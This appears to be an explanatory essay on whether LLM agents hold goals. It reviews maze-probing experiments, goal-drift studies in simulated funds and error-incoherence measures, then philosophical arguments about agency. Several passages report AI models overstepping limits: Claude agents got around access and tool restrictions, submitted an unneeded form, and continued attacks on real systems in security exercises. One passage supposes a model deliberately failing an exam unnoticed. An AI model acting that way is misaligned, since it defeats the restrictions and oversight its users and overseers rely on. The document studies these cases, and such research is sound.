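Arghal and colleagues looked for a goal inside GPT-OSS-20B while it acted as an agent in mazes between 7 and 15 squares wide. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. An agent with a habit of moving right, for example, would have done worse in some of these versions.

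The agent could fetch a key that it needed, but useless keys also attracted it. In the maze without a door, 97.2% of its moves were optimal on average, and 75% of the non-optimal ones went towards the key. In another maze, the agent could choose between two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. It collected the key 67.3% of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress, and that the instruction in the prompt didn't always override this association.

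To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes on its activations at the last few tokens before it began to reason. Each probe used the activations and a square's coordinates to classify the square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. In 11-by-11 mazes, a linear probe got 39.1% of the squares right and a probe with an extra layer got 75.7%. The resulting map usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but it also marked neighbouring squares and often missed walls. Even in the largest mazes, the map's best estimate of either position was less than two squares off on average.

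A blurred map could explain some of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the goal is three squares directly above the agent, but the decoded map puts it one column further left. Moving left would then waste a step in the real maze but be a good move on the map. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures may come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

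The 58% is hard to interpret without a baseline. The agent has only four possible moves, and two are often equally good, so some mistakes would match the map by chance. For every size of maze, the agent's moves also fitted the real layout at least slightly better than they fitted the map. The probe must therefore have missed some of the information the model was using.

### Before and after reasoning

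For their main finding about reasoning, Arghal and colleagues compared these activations with others from the end of the model's reasoning, just before it output a move. By that point, the accuracy of the decoded map had fallen from 75% to 60%, and both the agent and the goal had become harder to locate.

They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from the activations. It predicted all ten at once, so that no prediction could depend on an earlier one. A decoder that predicted one move at a time could score well without finding a plan, because an agent that has just moved right twice will often move right again. To check whether the decoder was solving the maze by itself, they varied its size. The largest version should have done best if it was, but a version with two layers did better overall than one with four.

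The decoder identified the next move 66.5% of the time from activations after reasoning, up from 41.5% before. For sequences of five or more moves, however, it did better with the activations from before reasoning, predicting the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of runs and the first seven in 3.8%. Random guessing would get five in a row about 0.1% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations away from its surroundings and longer plans, and towards choosing the next move.

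The controls don't rule out a simpler explanation for the longer sequences. If the activations indicate only that the goal is somewhere below and to the right, a decoder can learn to predict a few moves right and a few moves down. Those predictions would sometimes be correct even if the model had not chosen a route. This would also explain why long sequences became harder to decode when the goal's position did. Because the goal's direction alone could be enough to beat random guessing, a decoder given only that direction would be a better baseline.

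The model may still have kept track of the goal after the map faded, because the grid is still in the prompt and the model can look back at it when necessary, much as Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B look back at the word they have to rhyme with. Some information about the goal became slightly more precise. The average error of a probe trained to estimate the agent's distance from the goal fell from 3.16 steps before reasoning to 2.67 afterwards.

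Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the information that the probes decoded. They made pairs of mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both, and replaced activations from one maze with activations from the other, a method called patching. Patching a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, either at the grid tokens or at the tokens where the probes had worked. Patching all the layers at once changed the move, but only at the grid tokens or just before the answer.

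The successful patches are weak evidence of how the model uses the goal. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is close to showing the model a different maze, and replacing every layer's activations just before the answer is close to copying the other answer. The unsuccessful patches don't prove that the model ignores the map, because the team patched only three layers, one at a time, and the other layers still contained the original position. In Sokoban, too, an edit based on the wrong representation made information look less important than it was. It is therefore still unclear whether the decoded map influences the agent's moves.

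### Whether scaffolding creates, exposes or redirects goals

The goal's position was already readable before GPT-OSS-20B began to reason, so that information came from the prompt and from whatever the model had learned in training about reading such prompts, not from its reasoning. The Sokoban network also learned how to build routes during training. A scaffold around a trained model changes its input, and through that its activations, but not its weights. Training a model to reason does change its weights. This training may have shaped how GPT-OSS-20B represents mazes, but Arghal and colleagues didn't compare it with a version that lacked it.

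Written reasoning exposes only part of what happens inside the model. In Okcu and colleagues' maze, the same model had usually settled on a move well before that move appeared in its text.

The evidence fits redirection best. As the model reasoned, the information that probes could read shifted from the maze's layout towards the next move. Okcu and colleagues also changed the model's moves by giving it reasoning from a different decision, whereas patching single layers did not change them. For this model, the evidence that the written text affects the agent's moves is therefore stronger than the evidence that the decoded map does. Redirection isn't always towards the goal, because borrowed reasoning can also lead the agent away from it.

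This conclusion rests mainly on one small model in mazes it could see in full. When Arghal and colleagues hid the unexplored parts of the maze, the agent often doubled back or headed for known dead ends, and its reasoning focused almost entirely on the next step. GPT-5.1-Thinking also doubled back and revisited dead ends in the same test. The team left these mazes out of the main study because they couldn't tell whether such failures came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

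Their experiments also used no separate planner, memory store or search program. The Sokoban network carries its route forward in its activations from one move to the next. The maze agent starts each move with a fresh prompt that shows only the current grid, so it has to work out any route again. A scaffold's memory can preserve the route between calls as text, which reasoning within a single call can't do. But the model still has to use that text, and Mehta and Datta found that a plan's effect on the activations can fade quickly.

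## Whether agents keep to a goal over long tasks

A written plan can stop influencing an agent's actions without much harm if the agent still acts on the goal the plan was meant to serve. Under Premise 3, a system is goal-directed if it selects its actions based on a goal and a plan. A critic can reply that well-chosen steps aren't enough, and that the agent should also keep to the goal over time and despite distractions, and drop it when told to.

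Agents can fail this test in different ways. Suppose a user tells an agent to reduce the carbon emissions of a fund's investments. After enough complaints about poor returns, the agent might start buying shares in oil companies, which is goal drift. It might make random errors, choosing well on one run and badly on the next. Or it might bypass a paywall without permission to get emissions figures. Drift and random errors suggest that the goal has too little influence on the agent's behaviour, while breaking a limit suggests that it has too much.

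### Drift under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, built a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions at the start of the context, they made the model a portfolio manager and told it either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. At each step, representing a quarter of a year, the agent received new prices and messages and traded stocks. The stocks were either profitable and high-emission or cleaner and less profitable, so no purchase could serve both goals.

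In the first test, messages pushed the agent towards the other goal for 30 steps. News articles described competitors doing well, and clients and employees complained by email, but nobody directly told the agent to change its goal. Once it had bought the wrong stocks, approving articles encouraged it to continue.

The score for drift compares each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. If φ is the share of the available money that the agent invests in stocks that serve its assigned goal,

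drift through action = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_run).

An agent that invests 80% of its money in the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. Because the score is the difference between the two, mistakes the agent would have made anyway don't count as drift.

The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all long superseded, with 20 random seeds per condition. When the prompt only stated the goal, every agent drifted, with drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell significantly for all four models and both goals when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other.

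The agents may have drifted without forgetting their goal. Emails that appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which developers train models to value, worked better than emails that bluntly demanded a change. An agent that gave up profit for lower emissions may have been acting on values from its training, and the stronger wording may have made clear which consideration the user wanted to come first. However, the agents drifted in both directions, so a built-in preference for clean stocks can't explain all of the drift.

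### Returning to the original goal

In a harder test, the agent's assigned goal was to minimise emissions, but its instructions were to pursue profit first, as a means to that end, until the fund met a condition such as reaching a certain size. The agent then had to notice that the fund had met the condition, buy clean stocks and sell the polluting ones it had collected. A second score, drift through inaction, measured how far the polluting stocks' share of the final portfolio exceeded their share in the baseline run.

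In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 steps. But in the hardest version, which combined that phase with pressure from messages, it scored 0.72 for inaction because it failed to sell its old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, without any pressure.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's past responses with random strings, drift rose with the number of such responses, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because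 most of the correlations with drift in the original test were not statistically significant.

Another experiment supports this explanation more directly. At the end of the profit phase, the team cleared the agent's context but left its portfolio and system prompt unchanged. Drift no longer rose with the length of the phase. The agent still had a complicated portfolio to sort out, but its context no longer contained dozens of examples of it chasing profit. This looks like what psychologists call habit, except that the repetition is in the context rather than the weights, and deleting the history can remove it.

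More memory doesn't always help an agent keep its goal. On ARC-AGI-3, preserving GPT-6 Astra's earlier work greatly improved its score, because what it had learned about a game remained true. In the simulated fund, the record of earlier purchases became misleading as soon as the goal changed. A scaffold that kept the goal and the current holdings but dropped the old decisions would suit the fund better.

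### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models resist the original pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) ran the same simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Every model except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift.

The researchers then had each model take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal for 30 steps. The system prompt still assigned the profit goal, but the history showed an agent investing for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning usually kept investing for low emissions. Reasoning models did this less, though some seemed to identify the right goal and still failed to act on it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

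These results mean that when a scaffold hands work from one model to another, a strong model may copy a weak one's mistakes. They also show that zero drift in the first test was limited evidence of a firmly held goal. The agent's own history had been consistent with its instructions throughout, so it could have done well by repeating its earlier actions.

Another test came closer to measuring whether an agent drops a goal when told to. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the experimenters edited its system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch when it answered without reasoning, but usually switched when it reasoned first. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and Qwen3-235B didn't. Comparing Sonnet with and without reasoning comes close to isolating the effect of written reasoning. But the experimenters didn't tell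 the agent that its prompt had changed, so it saw a goal that contradicted its earlier actions. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether it missed the new instruction or chose to stay with its earlier course.

Reasoning didn't always help Sonnet. When it took over from GPT-4o mini after a planned change of goal, it did no better with reasoning than without. Several models in that situation put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. Arike and colleagues had found the same failure to undo past actions.

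Clearer instructions helped some models. One version of the prompt explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget for the goal, including money already invested in stocks. GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly after taking over only when the prompt included this requirement. Most other models improved slightly or not at all. Some of the measured drift may therefore be uncertainty about what the user asked for. Reminders during a run may also help. Liu and colleagues got better results when they repeated a coding agent's plan every five steps, but they measured success at fixing bugs, not whether the agent kept to a goal.

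### Errors without a direction

An agent that drifts from profit to low emissions at least replaces one recognisable goal with another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how often models fail in this consistent way and how often they simply fail differently each time. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

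Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose an agent has to save a file in folder A, and there are three wrong folders, B, C and D. We can write each choice as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen folder and 0 for the others. The error of a choice is the sum of the squared differences from (1, 0, 0, 0), which makes it 0 for folder A and 2 for any other folder.

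| Where the agent saves the file | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A 40%, B 60% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

In the last row the average choice is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so the squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48, and the remaining 0.72 is variance. The agents in the last two rows fail equally often, but the one that keeps choosing B looks more like it is choosing for a reason. If an agent were steadily pursuing a goal other than the user's, its failures should tend to serve that goal, so we would expect them to resemble one another. Mostly inconsistent failures are therefore evidence against a stable, unintended goal.

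Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and, on the software tasks, with the number of actions. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample. The main results for the multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version of the split, but the squared version gave similar results.

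Questions that need longer reasoning are usually harder, which could explain the trend. So the team also compared the longer half of the attempts at the same question with the shorter half. The longer half was about as accurate but had much higher error-incoherence.

When the experimenters raised the amount of reasoning that the developers' settings allowed, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so making a model reason more doesn't necessarily make it less coherent. A long attempt may be a sign that the model doesn't know how to proceed and is trying one approach after another. Averaging several attempts also reduced error-incoherence, because it divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging eight choices by the agent in the last row of the table would reduce its variance from 0.72 to 0.09 and its error-incoherence from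 0.60 to about 0.16. A scaffold can average answers to a question, but it can seldom average actions in the world, because an agent often can't undo them.

Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were about as incoherent as the smaller ones, or more so, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

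### How much the split can show about goals

That last result points to a limit on what error-incoherence can show. An archer whose arrows land all round the bullseye is inaccurate but clearly aiming at it. Similarly, high variance in an agent's errors is evidence that it isn't consistently pursuing a wrong goal, but it may still be pursuing the right one badly. Error-incoherence is therefore closer to a measure of unreliability than of whether an agent pursues the task its user set.

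A consistent goal can also produce inconsistent answers. A model that wanted to fail an exam without attracting attention could pick a different wrong answer each time, so its errors would have high variance. How much of the error counts as variance depends on how the experimenter describes outcomes. If the only outcomes were "pass" and "fail", the same model would look perfectly consistent.

With just two outcomes there is a further difficulty, because error-incoherence then depends entirely on how often the agent fails. If it fails with probability p, the squared bias is proportional to p² and the variance to p(1 − p), so

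error-incoherence = 1 − p.

An agent that fails 90% of the time gets an incoherence score of 0.1, and one that fails 10% of the time gets 0.9, so rare failures count as incoherent whatever caused them. This doesn't explain the finding about long reasoning, because models failed more often on the questions that took them longest, which should have lowered the score. But it matters for the rare, serious failures that people worry about most. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope of a security exercise in 9 of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. If those nine runs count as failures, the score is 1 − 9/43, or 0.79, however steadily the model pursued its task within each of them.

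Hägele and colleagues note as a limit that their tasks had clear right answers and, they believe, no important mismatch between what developers rewarded and what developers intended. With such a mismatch, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve, because better models will pursue the badly chosen reward more reliably. They also acknowledge that bias is hard to define for open-ended tasks. Hidden goals would have the most opportunity to appear in those tasks, whereas an exam question gives a model little opportunity to pursue anything except the answer.

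### Carrying on past a limit

Some agents keep to a task too firmly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four groups of cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites and servers. In two groups, Claude got around a restriction, either on access to data or in its own tool for fetching web pages. In the other two, it exploited a basic software flaw or submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic considers the cases minimal in impact and much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier.

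We would expect a goal-directed system to work around obstacles. But developers train agents on tasks that count as successes only when finished, and such training could also produce a general habit of carrying on, with enough skill to get past obstacles. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case in which the model's job was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model submitted a form that no user needed, so the action served only to complete the exercise.

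Experiments on the earlier incidents are more informative because researchers changed the situation and observed what the model did. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. Researchers studied the models' behaviour in three of the incidents in depth, partly by restarting runs midway and editing the evidence the model saw.

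Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue the attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it still continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped unprompted in the original incident after realising that its environment was real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

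Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether the action was permitted, so it is hard to attribute to a blind habit of finishing. Mythos 5's behaviour is more ambiguous. It could reflect a strong pursuit of the assigned result or a habit that only a very clear signal interrupts. None of the edits distinguishes between these explanations, because none made the result worthless. A test closer to spoiling the rat's food pellets would be to tell the agent midway that the user already has the answer and no longer needs it. An agent working for the result should then stop, while one acting from habit might still look for a way round the next obstacle.

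Anthropic found no sign that the models in the four incidents had goals beyond the assigned task. It describes the problem as recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. It searched its training data for the source of that tendency and found no single cause. Examples occurred during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which counts against training having directly rewarded this kind of reasoning. Training may still have rewarded persistence itself. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, so models that can do similar work differ considerably in how they behave here.

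Whether an agent that works around a restriction has kept its goal depends on how much of the user's request the goal includes. A user who asks for data normally wants it obtained by permitted means. The agent has persisted if its goal was only to get the data, but if the goal included the restrictions, the agent abandoned part of it the first time it worked around one. Premise 3 therefore requires an agent both to persist and to respond when the user changes the goal or limits how to reach it. The evidence that current agents respond reliably in these cases is much weaker than the evidence that they can persist.

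## Whether the goal belongs to the model, the program or the user

Premise 4 is that the AI agent itself pursues the goal, rather than the program around the model or the user who set the task. An agent could keep to a goal for a month, drop it on request, and still not meet this condition if the goal belonged to the program or the user. Similarly, when a marionette chases a ball across a stage, the goal belongs to the puppeteer.

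### Three ways to organise a party

Suppose Maria wants to hold a Valentine's Day party for twenty friends in a café. In one set-up, she tells the model this in a single sentence. The model writes a plan, sends the invitations, asks the guests what they would like to do and books the café, and it revises the plan if something goes wrong. In a second set-up, a developer has written a program with fixed steps for inviting the twenty friends, booking the café and ordering the food. The program calls the model at each step only to write the message. In a third, Maria supplies every step herself. She tells the model to write an invitation to Ana, then one to Ben, then a booking request, and the model does each task and waits for the next.

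If nothing goes wrong, the party is the same with each set-up, and a guest couldn't tell which one produced the invitation. We can replace one part at a time to find out what steers the actions towards the party. The table shows what we would expect.

| What we replace | The model plans | The program fixes the steps | Maria gives every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated goal, with a farewell dinner for four | A new plan, with four invitations and a smaller booking | The messages may mention a dinner, but the program still invites twenty people | Nothing changes until Maria changes her instructions |
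| The model, with a much weaker one | The plan may fail, and with it the party | The invitations are worse, but the party probably goes ahead | The invitations are worse, and Maria can correct them |
| The program, with a plain loop that has the same tools | The party probably goes ahead | The party happens only if the model can now plan it | Little changes |

The first row is the most informative. When the model plans, changing the goal in the prompt changes the steps, because the model works out the steps from the goal. With the fixed program, the developer worked out the steps in advance, with a party in mind. In the last set-up, Maria works them out as she goes along. The model may still be pursuing a smaller goal in those two cases, such as a clear invitation to Ana, so we have to say which goal we mean when we ask whether the model has one.

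Many real agents combine these designs. When Oota and colleagues had a program enforce the agents' plans, success on household tasks rose, and part of that improvement was due to the program.

### The language-agent argument

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing agents have goals of their own. They conclude that things can plausibly go well or badly for these agents, but only the first stage of their argument matters for premise 4. There they argue that the agents have beliefs, desires and plans because stored text plays those roles in producing the agents' actions.

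Their main example is the generative agents that Park, O'Brien and colleagues built in 2023. These agents live in a simulated town called Smallville, where they receive descriptions of their surroundings and act by producing text. Each one starts with a written backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. The program adds everything the agent observes to a "memory stream", a file of sentences. Because the file is long, the model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) identifies which entries are important and relevant. The program also prompts the model to draw general conclusions from these memories, such as conclusions about the agent's values or relationships. It has the model write a detailed plan for each day too, which the agent can revise as things happen. The conclusions and plans are also added to the memory stream.

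One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe how the agent went round the town inviting residents and asking what activities they would like, and how the residents' answers shaped the party. They point out that without this goal, little would unify those conversations.

Their argument has five steps:

1. The agent's files contain sentences about what it has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do.
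2. These sentences have content. An observation can be true or false, and a desire can be fulfilled or not.
3. The sentences help to cause the agent's actions.
4. They do so in roughly the way common sense expects, so the agent tends to do what would fulfil its desires if its beliefs were true.
5. Anything with this content, these effects and this pattern is a belief or a desire.

Steps 2 to 4 correspond to three conditions set by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose theory, representationalism, treats beliefs and desires as internal representations with the right causal powers. Fodor thought people reason in an inner language of thought. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that language agents have one too, and that it is English. They add that an agent that meets Fodor's conditions should also meet those of less demanding theories. One is dispositionalism, on which wanting a party means being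 disposed to act in ways that would bring about a party if your beliefs were true. Another is interpretationism, such as Dennett's intentional stance.

### Whether the stored sentences do enough

Step 3 may hold for only some sentences. A sentence the model doesn't pick out as relevant can't affect that day's plan, and one it does pick out may still have no effect on what the agent does, as seemed to be the case for many declared plans in Oota and colleagues' experiments. The party sentence probably does have an effect, because little else in the file would lead a model to organise a party. A sentence saying the agent is friendly is less likely to, since the model would probably write friendly messages anyway. An experimenter could test the party sentence by changing the party to a chess tournament and seeing what the agent organises.

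Even if the sentences have effects, their role may be too limited to count as belief or desire. Somebody who wants a party will usually weigh it against money and sleep, and be disappointed if it falls through. Some theories require further features of this kind. On Eric Schwitzgebel's account, believing something includes being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so a system with only the matching behaviour and reasoning is at best a borderline believer. Psychofunctionalism defines belief and desire by the roles they have in the scientific study of human cognition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that it may exclude language agents, whose internal workings are so different from ours, though some philosophers object to the theory precisely because it excludes systems that work differently from us.

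An agent might also be disposed to bring about a party without being attracted to the idea. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw, although he saw nothing good in doing so. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a disposition counts as real attraction if it comes from reasoning about how to achieve the agent's basic goals. The agent that plans Maria's party might meet this condition, but the fixed program couldn't, because nothing in it reasons from the party to the booking. Experiments on whether written reasoning steers an agent's actions therefore matter here too, since an agent whose reasoning didn't affect its actions would be more like the man in Quinn's example.

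A critic might also say that these roles belong to the whole system, not the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini agree. They compare the model to a person's cerebral cortex, which does most of the thinking but isn't the person. They chose to write about agents because an agent with a memory stream behaves more regularly than a bare model, whose dispositions are often fleeting.

This makes their argument more plausible but limits what follows from it. If we gave the party-planner's memory stream to another capable model, we would expect the party to go ahead, and if we gave the same model a different memory stream, we would expect it to do something else. The memory stream therefore carries the desire for a party, and the model's weights would contain, at most, a readiness to act on sentences expressing such desires.

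### Puppeteers and roles

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recognise that their argument might also apply to cases where it shouldn't. A novelist might give her characters detailed beliefs and desires, then work out what each would do. The characters' behaviour fits the common-sense pattern, but we don't think they really want anything. Some philosophers ascribe beliefs and desires to companies such as Microsoft, which raises the same problem.

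Their solution is the Reality Requirement, which says that a system has no beliefs or desires of its own if the explanation of each of its actions depends on someone else's beliefs and desires about that action. This rules out the marionette and the characters in the novel. They think it also rules out Microsoft, because when the company sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and that lawyer acts on beliefs about Microsoft's actions.

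The requirement leads to the same conclusions about the party as replacing the goal. When Maria supplies every step, each invitation goes out because she thinks it should go out then. When the program is fixed, the developer has already decided on each step. When the model plans, Maria wants a party but may have no opinion about the message to Ana.

However, the requirement seems too strict as a test of whether a system has any beliefs or desires. A new employee whose manager dictates every action still has a mind, although the manager's beliefs help explain everything the employee does at work. The requirement is more useful for deciding who holds a particular goal. The employee may want to carry out each instruction well without caring about the project.

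The agent may also be only a character that the model plays. Perhaps the model works out what a party-planner in Smallville would do, as a novelist does with her characters. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan similarly describes chatbots as engaging in role play. *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents* notes that models often seem to predict text by simulating, and can simulate the goals and values implied by what people have written.

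Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the case for beliefs and desires is much weaker for models than for agents, and that if the model did have them, an AI system would still have beliefs and desires, which is all their argument needs. Whether they belong to the model or the agent still matters for prediction, because a model that is playing a part may behave quite differently when the prompt gives it another one. While the part lasts, the distinction may not matter much to anyone else, since a model that plays a party planner and has a working email account sends real invitations.

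### What philosophers say about the model

Shanahan and others have also observed that small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They separate the question of whether a model represents the world from the question of whether it is disposed to act on those representations, and they think the evidence for representation is strong. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then used probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

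It is unclear whether coding agents have dispositions to act. They break an objective into subgoals, write a plan and try again when it fails, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. But the user sets the objective, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour comes from a mix of training and instructions with no clear order of priority.

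Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies to the problem of instability. One is that each conversation creates a new agent, so the agent playing chess with you wants to win and has no interest in the poem you asked for yesterday. The other is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which leads to different behaviour in different conversations. The second reply is harder to test because almost anything an obedient model does could count as trying to please the user. The goal therefore predicts little unless we say in advance what would please the user.

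A memory store lets an agent carry information from one session to the next, and a program that repeats the instruction at every step may make the agent's behaviour more stable. By Goldstein and Levinstein's standards, such additions would strengthen the case for ascribing goals to the agent but do little to show that the model has goals of its own.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the view that a language model is like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written but has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Lederman and Mahowald first defend this view, arguing that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from human writing if the model takes its words from that writing and reliably combines them in ways people can understand.

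They then raise a problem for it. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for them and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who had attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him in the training data. On a standard theory, introducing a new name requires an intention to refer to somebody.

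The intention might be the user's. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that generates random prompts and happens to produce this one. Nobody intends anything by the prompt, but Lederman and Mahowald think that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre. Similarly, if a random program produced Maria's sentence and passed it to the agent, the agent would send invitations to a party that nobody wanted. The user's desire normally explains why the agent receives the instruction, but it isn't needed to explain how the agent gets from the instruction to the booking.

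Lederman and Mahowald take the relevant evidence to be how well beliefs, desires and intentions explain what a system does. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers many different circumstances and is easy to use. A planner would therefore strengthen the case for attributing these states to an agent if it made the agent's behaviour easier to predict from its goal, and weaken the case if it made the behaviour erratic. They stress that this is a modest standard, which many philosophers think spiders and fish can meet.

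Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, uses a similar standard but finds only one basic desire. After ChatGPT said that the novelist Balzac married in the Ukrainian town of Berdychiv, Frankish asked where Sally should go if she wanted to visit the place where Balzac, her favourite author, married. ChatGPT named the town. Frankish thinks the easiest way to predict such answers is to ascribe beliefs about Balzac to the model. In Frankish's view, however, the model has no desire to inform or advise anyone, because doing so would meet none of its needs. It only wants to play the "chat game" of giving replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. Frankish therefore describes language models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and hardly any desires.

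This conclusion is about chatbots, and Frankish's reasoning may support a different one about agents. Frankish ascribes more desires to people because their words belong to a much larger pattern of behaviour. An agent that books cafés and edits files also does more than chat, and we couldn't predict from a desire to play the chat game that it will look for another café when the first is full. The agent's lack of needs can't rule out a desire to organise a party, because Frankish ascribes a desire to play chess to a chess computer, which has no needs either. Frankish could reply that organising the party is just the agent's current move in a broader game of following instructions. The two descriptions would lead to different predictions if Maria told the agent to stop, and current agents do not always stop when they should.

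Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the most sceptical of these positions in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions. For example, the speaker's intention decides whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They say language models lack such intentions because their training teaches them only to predict tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

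One of their supporting arguments, that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whatever the word means, is weak because it holds only for the first list of numbers the model assigns to the word. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer then updates the list using the surrounding text, so later activations can differ between the two meanings. The claim about training is also too simple for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct final answer, whichever tokens lead to it. Frankish adds that the goal of predicting the next word is a poor guide to behaviour, because we would need very detailed beliefs about word sequences to predict anything from it.

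If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about meaning, at least part of step 2 of the language-agent argument is doubtful. The observations and plans in the memory stream would mean nothing, because the model wrote them, but the backstory could still have a meaning if a person wrote it. The agent would then have a meaningful goal and meaningless plans for achieving it. This is an odd result, but the goal would clearly belong to the people who set it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would want evidence that the model's internal states represent what words refer to and cause it to write those words, so better planning scores wouldn't change their minds.

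Another approach is to treat agency as a matter of degree, as Leonard Dung does. Patrick Butlin has asked what it takes for systems trained by reinforcement learning to count as agents. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) concludes that language agents already have some key properties of robust agency, such as using their general knowledge to deal with new situations, but it takes no position on whether they have wellbeing. If agency comes in degrees, planning and memory can make a system more of an agent without turning it into one at any particular point, and the results on scaffolding are more relevant than they are for a strict sceptic.

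### Goals that somebody else set

In all three of the party set-ups, the goal comes from Maria. We can call such a goal derived, meaning that the system wouldn't have it if no one had set it. Goldstein and Levinstein think derived goals weaken the case that an agent has real desires, because the desires we ascribe to it just repeat its instructions.

However, where a goal came from doesn't determine whose goal it is. A junior doctor may have gone into medicine because her parents wanted her to, and still want to be a doctor herself. It matters more whether the goal would last without its source. If her parents changed their minds, she would probably carry on, whereas Maria's agent should stop planning the party as soon as Maria cancels it.

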